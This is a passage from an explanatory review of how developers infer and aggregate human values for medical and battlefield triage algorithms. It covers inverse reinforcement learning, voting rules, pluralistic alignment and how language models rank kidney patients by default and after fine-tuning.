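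Suppose one group gives being in the same unit a weight of 1.0, so that its members choose a comrade over an otherwise identical casualty 73% of the time, and the other group gives it no weight. If a medic picks the comrade in eight of ten such pairs, a member of the first group is about six times as likely to give those answers as a member of the second. If the groups are equally large, the medic has about an 86% chance of belonging to the first.

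Existing versions of this method can handle only a limited set of features and situations, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation that adapts it for health data with hundreds of continuous measurements. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) looks for rules that all experts share while allowing their goals to differ. Its suggested use is cancer care, where all patients face the same limits on toxicity but some want the longest possible survival and others a better quality of life. This application is still future work. The method also requires the developer to choose the number of groups in advance.

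*Smart Imitator* instead ranks how clinicians decide as optimal, suboptimal or nonoptimal, and searches for rewards that explain the ranking. This suits cases where some doctors are clearly better than others, but ranking Hall above Price would assume an answer to the decision they disagree on.

Sorting experts by their goals can also go wrong when the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who all give treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high. If nobody records blood pressure and it is low in a quarter of patients, the doctors will seem to prefer B but give A by mistake a quarter of the time. A program that looks for groups might instead conclude that some doctors prefer A and others prefer B.

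Benac and colleagues assume the doctors are right and calculate the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the decisions look nearly optimal. They tried this on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Without adjustments, their model matched 63% of treatment decisions using all the recorded measurements and 55% using only the time. With adjustments, it matched about 90% in both cases, but the adjustments were more than twice as large when it used only the time. The size of the adjustments therefore gives some idea of how much information is missing. The higher match isn't evidence that the doctors were right, because large enough adjustments could make any decisions look optimal.

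### Why choices alone cannot reveal values

These methods all divide behaviour into what a person wants and how the person acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine that division. They define a planner as anything that turns a set of rewards into behaviour, so a person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any rewards, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour regardless. More data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

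Suppose Hall always treats the worst injured first. All of these explanations fit:

| What Hall wants | How Hall acts on it |
|---|---|
| The worst injured to get help first | Correctly |
| The worst injured to get help last | By always doing the opposite of what would achieve it |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |
| Only to make exactly these choices | Correctly |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one to the values and one to the planner, so it is barely longer. The last two need little more than a list of what Hall does. A realistic account of Hall also has to specify every bias and its strength, so it is probably longer than either. They offer this last claim as a conjecture,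 but their argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

A developer can dismiss the second explanation because nobody would believe it. The choice is harder when both explanations are believable. Jarrett and colleagues simulated two diagnosticians who considered a wrong diagnosis 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. Ideally, they would have declared a disease after three positive tests, but both usually did so after two. One overestimated how much each test showed, while the other read the tests correctly but stopped too early. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimated the ratio at 2.7 for the first and 2.6 for the second. A developer relying on these estimates would have concluded that neither cared enough about wrong diagnoses, although both had the intended values.

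Even when people make no mistakes, several sets of values can fit their choices. Suppose Hall sends every serious casualty to the helicopter. Hall may value evacuation for its own sake or only because it saves lives, and we can't tell which from the record while the helicopter is the best route to a surgeon. If a field hospital opened next door, a program that used the first set of values would keep calling the helicopter.

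### Adding what the choices leave out

Seeing Hall work near a field hospital would settle the question about the helicopter. More generally, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. But the proof holds only if the developer already knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Varied cases can't rule out the possibility that Hall always does the opposite of what Hall wants, because Hall's choices could be the same in every case either way.

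Ruling out that explanation requires an assumption about how people err. The logit model, for example, assumes that the higher-scoring option is always the more likely choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be derived from observation. People constantly make these assumptions when they judge what others want, and they often agree. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of value learning, but it shows that the result depends partly on assumptions, which a developer should state and defend.

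An observer can infer more about a person's values by making stronger assumptions about how that person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's losses from bad choices become negligible on average, the observer can generally infer the learner's favourite action in each situation but not how the other actions compare. Assuming that choices follow the logit pattern makes it possible to estimate how they compare, but those estimates are only as trustworthy as the assumption. A more cautious approach is to report every set of rewards that fits, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does for several imperfect experts.

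Another option is to fix either the beliefs or the values and infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who clearly want to win the game, so their choice of serve reveals what they believe about their chances. In triage the values are in doubt, so it makes more sense to fix the beliefs. The developer can do this by giving Hall and Price the same survival figures, provided both find them credible.

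Deliberately changing a case can also separate values from errors that look the same in a record. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased person in one environment can be indistinguishable, by observation alone, from an unbiased person in another where the rewards are on a different scale. Someone who can change the environment may be able to tell them apart. With the simulated diagnosticians, a researcher could state the probability of disease instead of showing test results. The one who misread the tests would then wait for the right level of certainty, while the one who stopped too early would still stop too early.

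Stated reasons are another source of evidence. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) looks for treatment goals in clinical notes, partly because asking clinicians to compare treatments is expensive. The theorem still applies to stated reasons, because using them requires assuming that people know and report their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can change how people assess themselves. But a stated reason and a choice are unlikely to be misleading about a person's values in the same way by accident, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone.

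### Rules that no weighted sum captures

A developer can have the right assumptions about error and still use the wrong kind of score. For instance, one of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum fitted to such a person's choices between patients with no, one or two children might give each child a weight of 0.5. It would then predict an 82% chance that the person would choose a patient with four children over a patient with one, when the person is indifferent between them.

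Replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no question would solve this, but it wouldn't help if one feature changed the importance of another. Suppose ten extra years of life are worth 1 point for a patient without children and nothing for a parent. Adding separate scores for years and children would give those ten years the same value for both patients, and a compromise of half a point would be wrong for both.

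*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that allows for such rules. It learns how a person converts each feature into points, allowing the conversion to depend on another feature, and then compares the totals. In the model fitted to one participant, extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents, and a first dependent mattered much more than a second.

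The more flexible model was hardly better at predicting people's choices:

| Choices | Weighted sum | Model of Cousins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people comparing kidney patients | 90% | 90% |
| 40 people comparing patients with other features | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated people who followed simple rules | 85% | 89% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would see little reason to use it on real people. A weighted sum and the true rule probably favour the same patient in most comparisons. They differ in unusual cases, where the right values matter most, so a test on ordinary cases can miss the problem.

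*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that even very mild errors in the assumed link between values and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the logit model tolerates many kinds of mistake that a model in which people always choose the best option does not. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how situations follow one another or how much people discount the future. The medic with one tourniquet illustrates the first of these problems.

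The logit model can also fail when a third option appears, because it assumes that another casualty doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Suppose the medic from the first example chooses comrade A over stranger B 62% of the time, and then a second stranger arrives who is exactly like B. The model predicts that A's share will fall to 45%. But the medic may be choosing between helping a comrade and helping a stranger, in which case A's share should stay at 62%. A developer who plans to use weights from paired comparisons in a mass-casualty event should test them on groups of three or more casualties.

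Vetoes are another difficulty. Suppose Hall would never take a tourniquet off one living casualty to use on another. A weighted sum can represent this only as a large penalty, say −5. At 0.5 per ten points of survival and 1.0 for the unit, a comrade whose chance of survival would rise from 0 to 100% scores 6, which outweighs the penalty, so the algorithm would remove the tourniquet 73% of the time. It is safer to write the veto as a separate rule that the algorithm checks before calculating any scores. The developer can't tell a veto from a very large weight using Hall's record unless it includes a case extreme enough to outweigh the penalty, so the developer has to invent one and ask Hall about it.

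## Choosing whose judgement the algorithm follows

Some vetoes come from the law and apply to both Hall and Price. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only medical urgency may determine the order of treatment. But In the Moment's researchers measure some decision attributes that are unrelated to urgency, two of which are affiliation focus and merit focus. A developer who accurately estimates Price's weights will learn how strongly Price favours comrades, and must then decide what to do with that estimate.

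The conflict with the law is clearest when a comrade is treated before someone with worse wounds. On a strict reading, the Convention doesn't authorise using loyalty to choose between equally urgent casualties either, so a neutral rule, such as treating whoever is nearer, seems safer.

### Measuring a preference without copying it

Such attributes are still worth modelling. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios for testing language models and labels the scenarios with attributes known to influence human judgements. The labels describe how people decide without endorsing it. An army could use similar scenarios to find out whether its medics favour comrades, or whether a language model does so without being told to.

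Developers may also have to measure a preference to remove it. If Price gives unit membership a weight of 1.0 and distance no weight, but the comrade was also the nearer casualty in 80% of the otherwise equal pairs on record, Price will have picked the nearer casualty about 64% of the time. A model fitted to those choices without information about units would give nearness a weight of about 0.57, and would keep favouring comrades whenever they were nearer. If the developer includes unit membership, the model can estimate its weight separately from that of nearness, and the developer can then set the weight on unit membership to zero.

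An operator who can set the weight on favouritism to zero can also set it to 3. A medic who favours comrades may be more willing to delegate to a program that does the same. Listing a favouritism score beside risk tolerance can also make favouritism look like one more personal style. A biased program also affects everyone it is used on, not just the casualties on one medic's shift. Measuring favouritism for an audit, or to remove it, is therefore much easier to defend than offering it as an alignment target.

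One way to enforce that distinction is to apply the law before people's values. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system for self-driving cars that consults people's preferences only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and legal constraints haven't settled it. Their data come from a website that described potential victims by gender and profession, among other things, and they question whether a car should consider such details at all when deciding who lives. In triage, the same order would mean ranking casualties by urgency first and using a value profile only to break ties. Value profiles would then decide far fewer cases, which may be the right result.

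### Expert, institution, public or patient

Even without the improper considerations, people with a legitimate interest in a decision can disagree. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the decision whether to give growth hormone to a 14-year-old boy who has always been short, at about the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaks at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test, which is below the normal level in the United States (10) but above the one many other countries use (7). He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones aren't maturing late.

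More research might settle where the threshold belongs, but it wouldn't resolve the other reasons people disagree. The doctor may worry about rare side effects from two years of daily injections that add little or nothing to the boy's height, while the boy may think that even 2 cm would be worth it. If he is treated, the insurer has to pay and the drug company earns money. Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4, then a leading language model, to consider the case as the doctor, as the insurer and as the boy's parents. In the version that Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports, the model recommended treatment when it played the endocrinologist and gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing it when it played the insurer.

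Each party's claim has a weakness. Experts know what treatments do and answer for the results, but being right about hormones doesn't make a doctor a better judge of what 2 cm is worth to a teenager. Institutions can adopt a rule openly and apply it to everyone, but they also have budgets. Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and one of Yu's co-authors, as saying that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars. The public pays for much of the care and donates the organs, but many people know little about the choices involved.

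The patient's claim is strongest when the medical options are close. Weinstein and Gurel, two physicians writing in the Los Angeles Times in July 2026, describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened after an AI symptom checker found an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. What she or he most wanted was to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication fitted that better and had good evidence behind it. Weinstein and Gurel estimate that about a quarter of US health spending depends on decisions in which patients' preferences matter. (Weinstein also works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems.)

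This argument applies to decisions that mainly affect one person. It can't settle who should receive the only available kidney, because every patient on the list may reasonably want it. For decisions like that, a policy that an institution adopts openly, after consulting patients, donors and staff, has a better claim to guide the algorithm than any one person's values. A hospital might therefore need at least two alignment targets: the patient's own priorities for the heart procedure and a published policy for the last intensive-care bed. The growth hormone case has features of both, since the boy bears the risks and other people share the cost.

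Often nobody deliberately chooses whose judgement an algorithm follows. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with feedback from only about 40 contractors. Even a short equation can contain a disputed value judgement that looks like a technical decision, such as the decision to maximise accuracy. Until 2021, US guidelines recommended adjusting a standard estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to direct measurements. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended an equation without race.

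### The Human Values Project

*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international research effort, starting from medical triage, to gather much more evidence about what different people would decide. A large part of it, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide, and what they think they ought to decide, across many clinical situations. According to Mount Sinai's report on a lecture Kohane gave in December 2025, the project measures how AI models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how well people can align them. The settings Kohane has in mind include rural India and cities in China and the United States.

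At a talk covered by Harvard Magazine, someone asked whether ethical codes would need to vary by ZIP code. Kohane replied that developers can and should adjust models to reflect local differences. This makes sense for a remote clinic that has to weigh a long journey against a small risk. It is less attractive where a community agrees on a prejudice, as the selectors at St George's did. The project can document what local people would decide, but someone still has to judge which of their reasons a program may use.

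A more modest proposal, which Kohane and colleagues made in January 2026, is to label clinical AI products with the values they already have. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that one tool may put saving money first while another favours patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, objected in March that no data existed to fill in such labels. The labels now look feasible, because in May Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated the priorities of 12 language models and 25 US physicians from their choices in 50 clinical dilemmas. But when other physicians reassessed which values each option served, the top priority stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, so a label naming a product's leading value would have been unreliable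 for the other six.

### Pooling opposite policies

Suppose a hospital has decided to follow its own senior medics and has ruled out improper reasons, but the medics still disagree. The hospital can combine their judgements, choose among them, or show the disagreement to whoever has to act.

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Everyone's answers, without names | One set of weights |
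| Vote among models | Enough answers from each person to model them separately | The option that wins the vote |
| Chosen panel | The same, and someone to choose the panel | The panel's predicted verdict, with the dissenters |
| One named person | That person's answers | That person's predicted choice |
| Range of options | A test of which options are defensible | Several options, with reasons |

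Pooling is the easiest of these, and it works well when experts share a policy and differ only by chance errors. It goes wrong when they have firm, opposite policies. Say Hall and Price each answer ten versions of the thief case, and Hall always treats the thief first while Price always treats the other casualty first. A pooled model fitted to the 20 answers gives the thief a 50% chance of being treated first, which neither medic would accept as a policy. The pooled data would also look the same if both medics had been guessing.

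Suppose each medic also slightly prefers the nearer casualty. In the pooled model, their large, opposite weights on injury and blame cancel, leaving only the small shared weight on distance. A program that picks the higher score will therefore always treat whoever is nearer, even though both medics care far more about injury and blame.

### The Borda count inside preference learning

With three or more options, pooling has a less visible effect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the model's input. In pooled data, this includes the identity of the person answering. The paper contains a proof that a standard Bradley–Terry model, given unlimited comparisons of this kind spread evenly over all pairs, ranks the options by their Borda count, which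 is each option's average share of the votes in head-to-head comparisons with the others. The Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, so a developer who thinks they are only fitting a model is in effect using a voting rule to combine people's answers.

Suppose ten doctors rank three options for a patient with low-risk prostate cancer. Six prefer monitoring, then radiotherapy, then surgery. The other four prefer radiotherapy, then surgery, then monitoring.

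| Option | Against monitoring | Against radiotherapy | Against surgery | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Radiotherapy | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Surgery | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model gives radiotherapy the highest score, although six of the ten doctors would rather monitor the patient. If the developer had left surgery out of the questions, monitoring would have won by 60% to 40%. The result therefore depends on the developer's decision to include surgery, which no doctor ranks first.

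The six doctors could also change the result by lying. If they claimed to prefer surgery to radiotherapy, radiotherapy's count would fall to 40%, surgery's would rise to 50%, and monitoring would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. On a panel of three to five trusted experts, one person could change the result by exaggerating.

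In this example the Borda count helps the minority, whose first choice is acceptable to everyone. But it can hurt a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for poorer students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 point of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning it gives students an average gain of 1.2 points. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

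The method fails here because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. More comparisons wouldn't help, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. A developer could instead ask people to rate the options and fit a model to the ratings. This gives more influence to people who care most, but also to people who exaggerate or hold extreme views, and raters use scales differently. In the college example, a simpler solution is to record family income and mention the grant to the students who need it.

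Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. An option that some people love and others hate gets a wide range, while one that everybody finds mediocre gets a narrow one. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A developer can therefore take a low figure as a sign that something important is missing, but can't tell from it what is missing or which experts are on which side.

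### Votes among learned models

To keep track of who disagrees, a developer can fit a separate model to each person and combine the models' predictions by voting. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. In each comparison, a visitor chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Since a car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, the researchers averaged the models' weights in advance and had the car choose the option with the highest score.

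This shortcut agreed with a Borda vote among the individual models in 98% of cases with two options and 95% of cases with ten. But these figures measure only how well the average reproduces the vote, and the vote itself may be wrong. Each individual model is based on about 14 answers, and in simulations even 30 answers per person led to the wrong winner about one time in six.

Voting has problems even when the models are perfect. Suppose three members of a transplant committee each apply one reasonable criterion to three patients.

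| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 35 |

Three committee members rank patients A, B and C for one kidney. The member who goes by waiting time ranks them A, B, C, the one who goes by benefit ranks them B, C, A, and the one who puts younger patients first ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so whoever gets the kidney, a majority would have preferred someone else. If the committee votes on one pair and then compares the winner with the remaining patient, the remaining patient always wins, so the person who sets the order of the votes effectively chooses who gets the kidney. A Borda count produces a three-way tie.

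No voting rule removes the problem entirely. Yu and colleagues cite a 1950 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that with three or more options, every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking has at least one of four serious defects: it doesn't work for some combinations of rankings, it can overrule a unanimous preference, its ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third, or it always follows one particular person.

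Averaging weights avoids this only by replacing 1.3 million voters with one set of scores, which can't produce a circular ranking. That makes it another kind of pooled model. It is also why, as Noothigattu and colleagues proved, all the common voting rules accept the option with the highest score once the weights are averaged. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their weights are larger. If Hall's weight on treating the thief first is 3 and Price's is −1, the average is 1, and the algorithm always follows Hall.

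Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging shortchanges minorities even when everyone's weights are the same size. They consider a majority and a minority, each with a single shared set of weights, and ask how often the minority gets its way on the cases that divide them. Applying their formula to a minority of 30% gives these results:

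| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Five sixths | 13% |
| All | 0% |

The minority has the least influence when it disagrees the most, and strategic behaviour makes this worse. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own just enough to bring the average back to what it wants. Feffer and colleagues found that if the two sides' exaggerations ever settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

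Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to pick a person at random for each case and follow that person's model. A 30% minority would win 30% of disputes, and nobody could gain by lying. However, a casualty's place in the queue would depend on a draw, which is hard to explain to a family. Methods based on the median are also harder to manipulate than averages. Feffer and colleagues would prefer people to discuss their differences as well as vote on them, which seems practical for five medics but not for a million website visitors.

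### The food-donation trial

Voting looks more promising with a small group of people who know the subject. Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which of several hundred organisations receives each food donation. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each trained a model of their own views. The models' rankings of the organisations then served as votes, combined by Borda count, on where a donation should go.

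Many participants answered up to 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The summary of the *WeBuildAI* project reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part made the process fairer. These results are encouraging, but a mistake in delivering bread is easier to correct than a mistake in using a tourniquet. Feeling that a process is fair also doesn't guarantee that poorer neighbourhoods get more food.

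A vote covers only the options on the ballot. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hinder distributive justice. Parents can rank the schools that exist, but they can't use the ranking to ask for better ones. Similarly, medics who vote on who gets the only tourniquet aren't deciding how many to pack, which might save more lives.

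### A chosen panel or a single person

A hospital may not want every opinion to count equally. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets the operator decide whose opinions count. The system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would judge a new case. The operator specifies a jury, for example six trauma surgeons, three nurses and three paramedics. The system repeatedly draws people who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It also shows who dissents, and it can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the outcome. If replacing one surgeon with a nurse is enough, the hospital knows that the verdict depends heavily on its choice of jurors.

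Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive online comments. The juries that 18 moderators designed had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Modelling people separately also predicted individual jurors' responses more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points against 1.05 for a standard pooled model.

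Jury learning shows whose values count, which a pooled model hides, but it doesn't ensure that the right people are chosen. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", and a hospital short of money could fill its jury with administrators who want to cut spending. The jurors' verdicts are also predictions, so a nurse may be recorded as supporting a decision that the nurse has never seen. When there are only a handful of experts, it would be better to ask them directly about the hard cases.

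The smallest possible jury is one person, whose profile can't produce a cycle or an unintended compromise. Patients can also know whose judgement the program follows. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) used Kohane's own judgement as the target. He decided which patient in each of 200 pairs of invented patients a clinician should see first, then compared his choices with those of three language models. All three matched him only a little better than chance, scoring between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

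These models are now old, so which ones matched Kohane best matters less than how easily that result changed. In some of the tests, he changed his rule slightly so that patients with eye pain always came first, and this produced large shifts in which models matched him best. A hospital that picks a model because it agrees with Kohane could therefore pick the wrong one for a colleague who differs from him on a single symptom.

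One person's oddities also matter more when they are built into a program. A patient who dislikes a doctor's advice can ask another doctor, but asking the same program again will probably bring the same advice. Chandak and colleagues asked each of their 12 models about every dilemma ten times. For 11 of them, the typical dilemma produced the same recommendation every time, including cases that split the physicians. The models' priorities differed about as much as the physicians' did, so consulting several models could restore some variety. But as Chandak and colleagues say, somebody would have to choose which models to include, how many, and how much each vote should count. Jury learning leaves the same decisions to the operator.

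### Three kinds of pluralism

It is also possible to preserve the disagreement instead of resolving it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism**, or range-showing, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
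- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

In the thief case, a range-showing program would describe both orders of treatment and the reasons for each. A steerable one would treat the thief first when set to Hall's profile and second when set to Price's. A distributional one would treat him first as often as medics do.

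Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a panel would split, or for trying out a survey before sending it to real people. It is poorly suited to choosing patients' treatment, because two identical casualties could be treated differently by chance. Sorensen and colleagues warn against such randomness where a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. Current models don't reproduce the spread of expert opinion anyway. In 24 of Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians, yet the models were no more likely to vary their answers on the dilemmas that divided physicians most.

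The same models came closer to showing the range in their explanations, which on average covered 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. But even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses recommended one option. A patient who reads that surgery respects one value and monitoring another, and then reads "I recommend surgery", hasn't learned that half of all doctors would have recommended monitoring. Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires a response to present the other reasonable answers too, not only the values behind them.

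*VITAL* (2025) used a set of health questions to test all three kinds of pluralism, and found that simply prompting a model covered more of the relevant values than a method that combines several specialised models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

An algorithm that shows a range of answers has to exclude some, or it will present nonsense as one side of a debate. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or a significant share of people would agree with it. The second test is too generous for medicine. It would have counted the defibrillator in Cutler and colleagues' survey as reasonable, because most of the cardiologists favoured it against the guidelines. A hospital could require both medical evidence and some expert support for each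 option, and state how many experts favour it.

Showing the range also leaves the decision to a person. That suits the teacher with the irregular heartbeat, who has time to think about the grandchildren. A medic with two bleeding casualties needs one answer, so somebody has to choose the alignment target before the medic sets out.

Steerable pluralism allows that choice but doesn't say who should make it. The insurer and the parents could each steer the same model to their own view of the boy's treatment. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) favours steerable models for organisations with different policies, but adds that a model's answers alone may not reveal whose policy it has followed. In one of the areas it tested, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A hospital that steers a model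 to its own policy should therefore check the cases where that policy and the model's default disagree, since in other cases the model would give the same answer whichever it followed.

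## Building a decision-maker that can be set to different values

Once a hospital has chosen an alignment target, a developer has to build a program that follows it. Most recent attempts start from a language model, which can process a written description of a casualty and can be given a new target without retraining. But a language model already favors some decisions by default, and the developer has to overcome that default where it conflicts with the target.

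### How language models choose by default

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares how nine language models and the people in three earlier surveys answered the same questions about kidney patients. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the ways their answers differed from people's matter more than which models differed.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with people less reliably about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents, while people favoured the one with more. Some other models agreed with people when dependents were the only difference, but not when age or drinking differed too.

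The researchers also used the eight invented patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally put age ahead of drinking, and many models did the reverse. Some models based every choice on one feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and might pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

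The differences were largest on the controversial cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The models matched people's choices when over 90% of people agreed, but most models often made the minority's choice when people were divided. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. A developer who tested a model only on easy cases would miss these problems with its default.

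The default also depends on how the developer asks. Swapping the two patients' positions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 5 of 14 comparisons, though it changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When the researchers removed the record of earlier questions from the conversation, GPT-4o switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3, faced with a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, simply picked whoever was listed as Patient A. (The paper also reports that several models reversed the same two choices at both higher and lower temperatures, but this looks more like two swapped rows in the results.)

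Language models hardly ever expressed indecision when choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. People chose to flip a coin in about 30% of their answers when McElfresh and colleagues gave them that option. Most models almost never did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the coin flip most often, did so far less than people. Replacing the coin flip option with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

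Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on trolley problems, in which saving some people means letting others die. Confidence varied more between models than within any one moral dimension. Randomly switching off parts of a model while it answered made it less confident and brought its choices closer to people's. This is a useful correction for overconfidence, but added randomness can't by itself identify which dilemmas people find hard.

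### What fine-tuning repaired

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The kidney researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on ten other choices by each person.

| Answers allowed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A or B | 54–58% | 69–77% |
| Patient A, patient B or a coin flip | 41–46% | 56–66% |

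After training, the models chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did, and chose patients with fewer dependents less often than before. The best model was only about as accurate as a decision tree (a simple series of yes-or-no questions) fitted to the same data, so a language model may not be worth the extra effort for cases that fit in a small table.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the flips that people made. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. That conclusion may be partly unfair, because each was a pooled model that saw the patients but not who was answering. Suppose that for every pair, 30% of people flip a coin. A model that also flips 30% of the time, without knowing who is answering, will still make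 70% of its flips where the person chose.

A pooled model can't be set to Hall or Price either. The researchers showed a model a few of one person's earlier answers, but this failed to recover that person's preferences. Fine-tuning a separate model for each medic would require many more answers from each, and more training whenever the target changed.

### Instructions and weighted votes

In the Moment's researchers first used instructions in the prompt to set a language model's values. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism, moral desert (much the same as merit focus), protocol focus (sticking to the rules) and continuing care (staying with the current patient). They labelled the answers as high or low on the attribute being tested. The prompt defined that attribute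 and described how someone high or low on it would decide.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the program ran each question ten times, five with the prompt for the target and five with the prompt for its opposite. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target prompt and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite prompt.

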